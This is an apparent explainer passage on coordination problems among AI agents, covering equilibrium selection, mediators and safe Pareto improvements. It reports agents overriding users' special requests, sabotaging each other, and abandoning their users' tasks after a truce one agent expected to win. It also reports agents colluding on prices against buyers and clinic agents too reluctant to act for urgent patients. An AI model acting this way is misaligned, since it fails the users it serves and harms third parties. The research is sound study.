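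In these results, all the agents on a team ran on the same model. In a mixed team, users whose agents respect other people's jobs would probably lose budget to users whose agents don't. A developer might then have a reason to make its agents less considerate, as with the stubborn agents in the concert game.

In the group orders and bookings, agents often overrode the user with an unusual request. In 65% to 77% of runs, depending on the model, at least one agent made a change that went against the request. One such user wanted only a side dish, and another offered to pay more than an even share so that others could pay less. Some requests concerned safety, such as eating early because of a medication schedule.

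The agent that placed the order was nearly always sent the request, but the message reached it before it ordered in only 47% to 67% of runs. Teams honoured the request 56% to 68% of the time when the message arrived in time and 19% to 36% when it didn't. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed cases with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, teams honoured the request in 73.1% of reruns with the rule, compared with 45.5% without it. Letting only a lead place the order made almost no difference.

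The clinic agents failed mostly because they were reluctant to act. Opus 5 agents often booked an urgent patient on a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Telling the agents to give urgent patients a same-day visit, act on information that arrives through another caller, and book before ending the call raised the team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the coordinator's. Messages between agents didn't help much. In the runs that allow a comparison, Opus 5 teams that could share only patient notes and the calendar succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 69.5% for teams that could also send messages.

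Agents can also settle a conflict peacefully in a way that fails some of their users. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of one model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.6 often sabotaged each other for hours, while 98% of runs with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to keep whichever version performed best. The Rust agent won, and the Go and TypeScript agents abandoned their users' requests. In one of these runs, the Rust agent's reasoning shows that it proposed the contest expecting to win. The choice of test decided which user benefited, as the choice of welfare function did in the concert game.

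### One adviser with many clients

Even if each user has a separate agent, the same company may provide many of them. In *Who Is Really Playing?*, Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026) study this case with a theoretical model, which assumes that people follow their provider's advice exactly and that each provider tries to maximise its clients' total payoff. In a single round, shared advice can lead to new equilibria only if some provider advises people in more than one role, such as both buyers and sellers. In that case, the effect of market share depends on the game.

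Take a prisoner's dilemma in which both players lose 2 if they cooperate and 4 if they defect. If only one defects, that player loses nothing and the other loses 5. One provider advises 90% of the people in each role, and another advises the remaining 10%. The large provider's clients mostly meet each other, so it tells them to cooperate. The small provider's clients mostly meet those cooperators, so it tells them to defect. The average losses are

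$$0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 5 = 2.3 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 4 = 0.4$$

for clients of the large and small provider respectively. The larger share is a disadvantage compared with the rival, but both groups do better than they would with independent advice, when everyone would defect and lose 4.

A provider's large market share helps its clients in a coordination game. Three people each choose 0 or 1, and those in the majority split 100 equally. Suppose a large provider and a small provider each pick one number at random and give it to all their clients. If they pick the same number, everyone gets 33.3. If they pick different numbers, the large provider's clients are usually in the majority and average 36, while the small provider's average 9.3. Over both cases, the large provider's clients average 34.7 and the small provider's average 21.3.

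Clients can also do best when their provider has a middle-sized share of users. In a third game, ten people each choose a number, and a prize of 100 goes to any group of exactly four who choose the same one. If two such groups form, they split the prize. Three providers advise five, four and one of the players. The provider with four clients can make them all winners, and they average 12.25. The largest provider has to leave one client out, so its clients average just under 10. The smallest provider's only client gets nothing.

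Companies mostly train current services to help one user at a time, so these results don't describe them. Shaki and colleagues suggest that as more people rely on these services, providers may start to pursue their clients' overall results. The model also leaves out the possibility that users switch providers. In the prisoner's dilemma above, people would want to join the small provider, but as they joined, its clients would meet each other more often and lose more.

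### Prices that suit the sellers

Sellers that coordinate well can harm buyers, who aren't players in the sellers' game. Suppose three sellers each pay a wholesale price of 10 for a product. Buyers take 30 units per round from whichever seller is cheapest, at any price up to 20. If all three charge 20, each sells 10 units and earns 100 per round. A seller that charges slightly less sells all 30 units and earns almost 300 that round, but if the others respond by charging 10 from then on, it earns nothing more.

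Let $\delta$ be the weight that sellers give each round relative to the one before. Keeping the price at 20 is worth more than undercutting if

$$\frac{100}{1-\delta} > 300, \qquad \delta > \tfrac23$$

The threshold is the same for any shared price above 10, because a lower price reduces the payoffs from keeping the price and from undercutting it in the same proportion. Patient sellers can therefore sustain any price between 10 and 20 in equilibrium. They all prefer 20, which costs buyers 300 more per round than a price of 10. With eight sellers, undercutting is more tempting, and $\delta$ has to exceed 7/8.

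Anthropic tested a pricing game with three to eight agents, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a way to send messages, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Anthropic considers this collusion, but matching prices are weaker evidence than an explicit agreement, because sellers who compete fiercely also end up charging the same price, just above the wholesale price. Anthropic gives no figure for how much the buyers lost.

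Copies of one model may be especially likely to keep prices up, since they tend to respond similarly to the same situation. Providers of advice could also sustain high prices. Shaki and colleagues prove a version of the folk theorem for providers, in which repeated play can sustain a wide range of outcomes even though providers see only how many people took each action, not who advised them. In the proof, providers take turns making secret, random test moves. If the others see a change larger than the provider under review could have caused alone, they know someone else has deviated and move on to the next provider.

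## Agreeing on an equilibrium before agents meet

Developers who expect their agents to meet could settle some questions beforehand. Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, treats the choice of which agent to deploy as a move in a game between principals. Each principal $i$ picks a learning algorithm $\sigma_i$, which determines how its agent acts and how it keeps learning after release. The agents then interact indefinitely, and $V_i$ is principal $i$'s long-run payoff. The algorithms form a learning equilibrium if, for every principal $i$ and every alternative $\sigma_i'$,

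$$V_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i}) \ge V_i(\sigma_i', \sigma_{-i})$$

This applies Nash's condition to whole learning algorithms instead of single choices. The developers choosing between flexible and stubborn agents for the concert game were playing a small game of this kind. Clifton assumes that each agent pursues exactly what its principal wants, so any failure in the model is a failure to coordinate.

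Ideally, the agents would be in equilibrium and also score well on a welfare function that every principal accepts. The principals could then trust the agreement, because none of them would gain by secretly deploying a different agent. But many sets of agents can meet both conditions. Suppose two developers each train a population to take turns in the concert game with payoffs of 3 and 2. One population opens with Bach and the other with Stravinsky. Agents average 2.5 within their own population, but two agents from different populations choose different concerts in every round and get nothing, because their developers shared an idea of fairness but didn't settle which concert comes first.

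Normative disagreement makes this worse. In Clifton's example, an asymmetric version of Chicken, player 1's payoff averages 1.75 and player 2's averages 0.5 if they alternate who swerves. If player 1 swerves in 12 of every 19 rounds, both average about 0.9. Either arrangement is defensible, since one gives the players equal turns and the other equal payoffs, but agents trained to follow different arrangements could crash repeatedly.

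Principals can agree to different degrees. They could build one joint agent, which would have no other agent to conflict with. They could deploy separate agents designed to work together. Or they could agree only on a procedure for choosing among equilibria, and use it only where a failure would be very harmful. In the concert game, a public coin toss to choose the opening concert would be enough. Other-play and coordination-friendly definitions are also small agreements of this kind, but they are for agents whose principals want the same outcome.

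### Agreements between developers

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* points out that choosing an agreement can itself be a bargaining problem. One set of compatible agents may favour one developer, and a joint agent has to trade off the developers' goals. Leaving the choice to more capable AI systems doesn't remove the problem, because they would also need a way to choose, and each might prefer a different one.

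The article argues that today's developers are better placed to agree because they know less about which agreement would favour them. The asymmetric concert game shows how this could work. Bach gives one player 4 and the other 1, while Stravinsky gives each player 2. A developer that doesn't know which role its agent will have expects 2.5 from Bach and 2 from Stravinsky, so both developers prefer Bach and have nothing to bargain over. The argument applies less well to a company that already knows most of its customers are sellers, so it is stronger for agreements made early.

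Developers would also struggle to write the agreement down. No line of code in a neural network defines a fair deal, so the Center on Long-Term Risk expects developers to agree on features of training, such as the rewards and the environment. That may not be enough, because some of Stastny and colleagues' agents settled on the concert with the smaller total payoff, even though they were trained to maximize that total. Developers would still have to test the finished agents together.

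The timing of deployment also matters. If one developer deploys well before the other, the second can adapt to the first. If they deploy at about the same time, their agents may fail to coordinate. If they keep releasing new versions, each has a reason to tolerate some early failures in the hope that the other will adapt. Their agents might also become compatible without any agreement, for example if both developers adopt the same third-party bargaining software because it performs best.

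Rohin Shah, who summarised the 2020 post for the Alignment Newsletter, thought the real difficulty was simply that an agent doesn't know enough about its partner, and that equilibrium selection problems are just one case of this. Principals who coordinate so closely that their agents know each other fully could deploy one agent instead of two. If only one agent knows its partner, the outcome should still be fairly good.

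Clifton replied that principals can agree on the features that matter, so that each agent knows its partner. No strategy is best regardless of what the other agents do, so the agents need a way to select an equilibrium, and they can use a welfare function that all the principals accept. Another commenter added that agents will encounter far more situations than their principals can discuss in detail. Two agents may therefore know a lot about each other and still clash.

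Shah's view fits the corridor well but the concert game less well. In the corridor, a robot that can predict which side its partner will take will get past. In the concert game, an agent that knows its partner will insist on its preferred concert gives way, as the learners did with Waldner and colleagues' fixed agents. Knowing the partner better prevents the mismatch, but the principal of the agent that gives way would still prefer an agreement made beforehand.

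### Different beliefs about a threat

Agents can also fail because they start from different beliefs about something only one of them knows. Game theorists usually avoid this by assuming a common prior, which means all players start with the same probabilities and know that they do. Separately trained agents have no particular reason to share one. Clifton calls this the prior selection problem and illustrates it with a threat.

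Suppose a target loses 2 if it gives in to a threat, and 10 if it refuses and the threatener carries out the threat. The target doesn't know whether the threatener has committed itself or is bluffing. If the target thinks the threat is real with probability $p$, it expects to lose $10p$ by refusing, so it gives in only if $p$ is above 20%. The threatener assumes the target puts $p$ at 40%, so it commits itself, expecting the target to give in. But the target puts $p$ at 10%, expects to lose only 1 by refusing, and refuses. The threatener carries out the threat and the target loses 10, although both acted sensibly on their beliefs.

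If giving in costs $c$ and the threat costs $h$, a committed threatener ends up carrying out its threat when

$$p_{\text{target}} < \frac{c}{h} < p_{\text{assumed}}$$

where $p_{\text{assumed}}$ is the belief that the threatener attributes to the target. If the two numbers are the same, this can't happen. At 40% the target gives in and loses 2. At 10% the threatener can see that the threat would fail, so it doesn't make one. A common prior therefore prevents the worst outcome, but *which* prior the agents share decides whether the target pays. For the same reason, the agents can't simply report their beliefs and take the average, because the target would gain by reporting a low number.

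Clifton suggests that principals agree on how to derive the probability from public data. Sharing the data isn't enough. Suppose 4 of 21 earlier threats turned out to be real. The observed frequency is 19%, but a common correction for small samples, which adds one imaginary case of each kind, gives 5 of 23, or 22%. If the target uses the frequency and the threatener assumes the correction, their probabilities are again on opposite sides of 20%.

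Sometimes data on past behavior can't show which type of agent one is facing. If every earlier target of a threat gave in, for instance, bluffers and committed threateners behaved identically, and no amount of such data would tell them apart. Clifton's *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* discusses this obstacle to forming accurate beliefs about other agents.

### Mediators

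A third party can help the players coordinate, for example by tossing a public coin. Private recommendations can sometimes do better than a public signal. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) works through an example in a version of Chicken.

| | B swerves | B drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| A drives straight | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The equilibria in which only one player swerves have a total payoff of 9, and the one in which both choose at random has an average total of 9.33. Suppose a mediator recommends that both swerve half the time, that only A swerves a quarter of the time, and that only B swerves the remaining quarter. The mediator tells each player only their own recommendation.

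A player told to swerve can infer a 2/3 probability that its partner was also told to swerve. Swerving then gives an average payoff of $6 \cdot \tfrac23 + 2 \cdot \tfrac13 = 4\tfrac23$, and driving straight gives the same, $7 \cdot \tfrac23$, so the player gains nothing by disobeying. A player told to drive straight knows that its partner will swerve, so obeying gives it 7, while swerving would give it 6. The two players' payoffs add up to 10.5 on average, the highest total that any correlated equilibrium of this game can reach. Each player's instruction must be hidden from the other, because a player who knew that both had been told to swerve would drive straight.

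Mediators can also act earlier, when principals choose their agents. *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2026) gives the example of two firms that each choose a format for their agents' negotiations. Firm 1 has a powerful language model and prefers free-form language, while firm 2 has a more limited model and prefers structured messages. If the formats match, the firm that prefers the chosen format gets 5 and the other gets 3. If they don't match, each loses 2.

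A mediator can settle this by promising a bonus of 8 to any firm that chooses free-form language while the other doesn't, which would raise that firm's payoff from −2 to 6. Free-form language is then each firm's best choice whatever the other does, so both choose it and the mediator never has to pay. The same promise for structured messages would lead both firms to choose those instead, also at no cost, so whoever runs the mediator decides which firm gets 5.

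Madmon and Tennenholtz also used data from bargaining between 13 language models, most of them from 2024 and early 2025, to model two users who each choose an agent. A platform would raise the users' total payoff by about 11% if it restricted both to Gemini models and excluded one older Gemini model that would add a worse equilibrium. Recommending pairs of models and giving vouchers to users who followed the recommendation would raise the total by about 30%, with vouchers worth about a tenth of the original total. A higher total can still leave one user worse off, so Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest that a mediator could be required to ensure that nobody loses.

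Rules like these have to suit a particular game. In *Learning to Mediate Equilibrium Selection in LLM Games* (ICML 2026), Liu, Riemer and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to train a mediator, rewarding it for the players' welfare. The players were language models, and the mediator had no access to their inner workings. The team tested it on classic matrix games, including repeated social dilemmas, and on a game of price competition between firms.

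In the matrix games, a version of the mediator that learned from the results of several rounds achieved significantly higher welfare than no mediator or one that always intervened, and did about as well as middling hand-written mediators. It intervened mostly in games where the models had trouble coordinating. A simpler version that considered only the current round did worse in the social dilemmas but matched the hand-written rules in price competition. The mediator could beat the best hand-written rule when the prompt suited it, but it worked poorly when the prompt changed. This is a serious weakness in practice because a developer can change an agent's prompt at any time.

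A mediator's reward also determines whom it serves. In a pricing game, a mediator rewarded for the sellers' total profit would help them keep prices high, while one rewarded for the buyers' savings would help bring prices down. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) studies a mediator that pursues its own objective. It starts without knowing the agents' payoffs, learns about them from the outcomes of play, and steers the agents with recommendations and payments. Over time, the average payment it needs shrinks toward zero. A platform could use such a method to benefit its users or itself.

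Principals have some protection if they can refuse the mediator. For example, in a prisoner's dilemma, each player might get 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator 1. A mediator could cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Delegating would then never give a player less than defecting, and would give more if the other player also delegates. However, *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of language models in social dilemmas, reports that no mediator can secure cooperation in this way in the traveller's dilemma or the trust game.

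In the concert game with payoffs of 3 and 2, a player may gain by refusing to use a mediator. Suppose the mediator tosses a coin if both players delegate, so that each gets 2.5 on average. If the mediator goes along with a player who refuses, A can refuse, insist on Bach and get 3. To prevent this, the mediator has to choose Stravinsky on B's behalf whenever A refuses, which limits A to 2. But if A insists on Bach anyway, both get nothing, so the mediator risks the same deadlock as two stubborn agents.

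### Safe Pareto improvements

Principals can also make a failure to coordinate less harmful without agreeing on an equilibrium. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes two countries that both want a desert with oil. Each appoints a representative to decide whether to demand it. By default, both representatives send armies, because an armed country does better whatever the other does. If both then demand the desert, they go to war.

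The countries could instead tell their representatives to leave the armies at home but to treat conflicting demands as if they were as bad as war. The table shows the countries' actual payoffs.

| Who demands the desert | Default, with armies | New instructions, without armies |
|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only A | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only B | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives still act as if a clash gives each country a payoff of −3, so the new game has the same structure as the old one and they should make the same choices. Whatever they choose, neither country ends up worse off, and both gain if both representatives demand the desert. This is a safe Pareto improvement. The countries don't need to know how likely a clash is. If each representative would demand the desert a quarter of the time, each country's average payoff would rise from 0.75 to 1.

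The new instructions don't change who gets the desert. A country that would have got nothing because its representative gave way still gets nothing. This makes the arrangement easier to accept, since neither side gives up a bargaining advantage, but it also preserves any unfairness in the default.

The guarantee assumes that representatives play games with the same structure in the same way, which is doubtful for language models. Hayler and colleagues changed how often models removed the wall in Cat and Dog just by replacing "on" and "off" with coloured lights. A model might likewise demand the desert more often if its instructions didn't mention an army, which could leave one of the countries worse off than before.

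Each country's instruction must also depend on the other's. If A disarmed unconditionally, B could send its army and gain 5, and A would lose 5. The countries therefore have to verify each other's instructions and check that each representative treats an unarmed clash as a loss of 3. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) point out in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* that this takes a great deal of insight into how a representative makes decisions. They look for commitments that others can check afterwards by watching what the players do.

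One such method is a token game. The players first commit to take particular real actions for each combination of announcements, then announce moves that mean nothing by themselves. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds payments between the players. In its version of Chicken, player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 a payoff of 0. Player 2 would never do this by default because swerving always gives it a higher payoff.

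| Choices or announcements | Original payoffs | Token game payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both drive straight | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only player 1 drives straight | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only player 2 drives straight | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If player 1 announces "straight" and player 2 announces "swerve", player 2 concedes in the real game and player 1 pays it 3, which leaves player 1 with 5 and player 2 with 3. Every original payoff $v$ becomes $0.5v + 2.5$, so the players have the same incentives as before but never do worse. A court could check the announcements, actions and payments without examining how either player reached its decision.

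Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each of seven sizes and found that payments made safe Pareto improvements available considerably more often. But a game can have several safe Pareto improvements, and the players may prefer different ones. Payments tended to make this conflict harder to resolve because they allow the players to divide the gains in more ways. The principals must then bargain over which improvement to adopt, although they can always fall back on the original game.

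*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes how agents can replace bad outcomes themselves. Each principal submits a program that can respond to the other's program. If both programs include compatible renegotiation steps and their default choices would clash, they switch to an outcome that is better for both principals.

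A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rival who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob leaves a market. Bob can make his agent care as much about preventing the rival from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If Bob's agent refuses and the rival burns the money, Bob loses nothing. In the earlier example of mismatched beliefs, a surrogate goal would spare the target's principal the loss of 10.

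This works only if the agent responds to both threats in the same way and the rival believes that it does. If the agent resisted threats to burn money more strongly, the rival would do better to threaten the advertisements. Oesterheld and colleagues tested language models on 101 scenarios that paired an ordinary threat with a surrogate threat that would be equally expensive to carry out. Explaining the surrogate goal in a prompt worked much worse than either fine-tuning or a three-step procedure. The procedure detects a surrogate threat, translates it into the corresponding ordinary threat, and asks the model to respond in a fresh context, where the model can't see that the threat is harmless.

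Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure matched the responses about equally well, but the procedure had fewer side effects on other behaviour. The fine-tuning experiments used GPT-3.5, so newer models may behave differently. A rival would also need evidence that Bob's agent actually used the procedure, and a good test score in Bob's own laboratory doesn't provide that evidence.

### What training and protocols leave open

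*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that better training of individual agents is unlikely to produce cooperation by itself. It defines cooperation as the process by which a society selects good equilibria and avoids bad ones. The paper calls training "solipsistic" if it treats the world as something that doesn't react to the agent. In its example, reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users, and restaurants respond by overbooking. People go without dinner while fully booked restaurants have empty tables, even though each system does what its designers asked.

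Trivedi and colleagues argue that a developer can't rely on predicting how others will react, because a widely used agent creates situations with no precedent in its training data, and other parties may change their behaviour if they know the agent is predicting it. Even a perfect prediction wouldn't give the developer the right to choose the outcome for everyone else. They also doubt that competition will eliminate uncooperative agents, because that would require repeated dealings between identifiable partners, and developers can retrain their agents or hide who runs them.

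The paper argues, without reporting an experiment, that cooperation is unlikely rather than impossible. One careful agent can solve some problems alone, as Alice does in Cat and Dog if she removes the wall. The concert game has no such move. Separately trained other-play agents coordinate well in Hanabi, but partly because their designers agreed on a training rule. Trivedi and colleagues recommend testing agents with partners that adapt to them, which would reveal some clashes that a fixed benchmark misses.

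Technical standards settle part of what agents need to agree on. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in 2024, gives agents a common way to connect to tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, released in 2025, lets agents advertise their abilities, exchange messages and track tasks. Two agents that follow it can understand each other's offers, but it doesn't specify a fair price, who goes first or a common prior. The choice of message format can also favour one side, as in the example with the two firms.

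Agents that don't agree on an equilibrium in advance can lose a lot of payoff even if they always reach one. *DICE* (2026) proves that if learning agents keep selecting a worse equilibrium with at least some fixed probability, their losses grow in proportion to the number of rounds. For example, if the worse equilibrium lowers the agents' combined payoff by 2 each round and they select it 10% of the time, they lose about 200 over 1,000 rounds.

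A protocol could include a few conventions, such as a shared source of random numbers and a rule for who gives way. It could also support safe Pareto improvements, though some kinds better than others. The Agent2Agent protocol lets agents work together without revealing their internal reasoning, which protects companies' secrets but prevents a partner from checking what an agent values. Token games need only a record of announcements, actions and payments, so they would fit such a protocol better.
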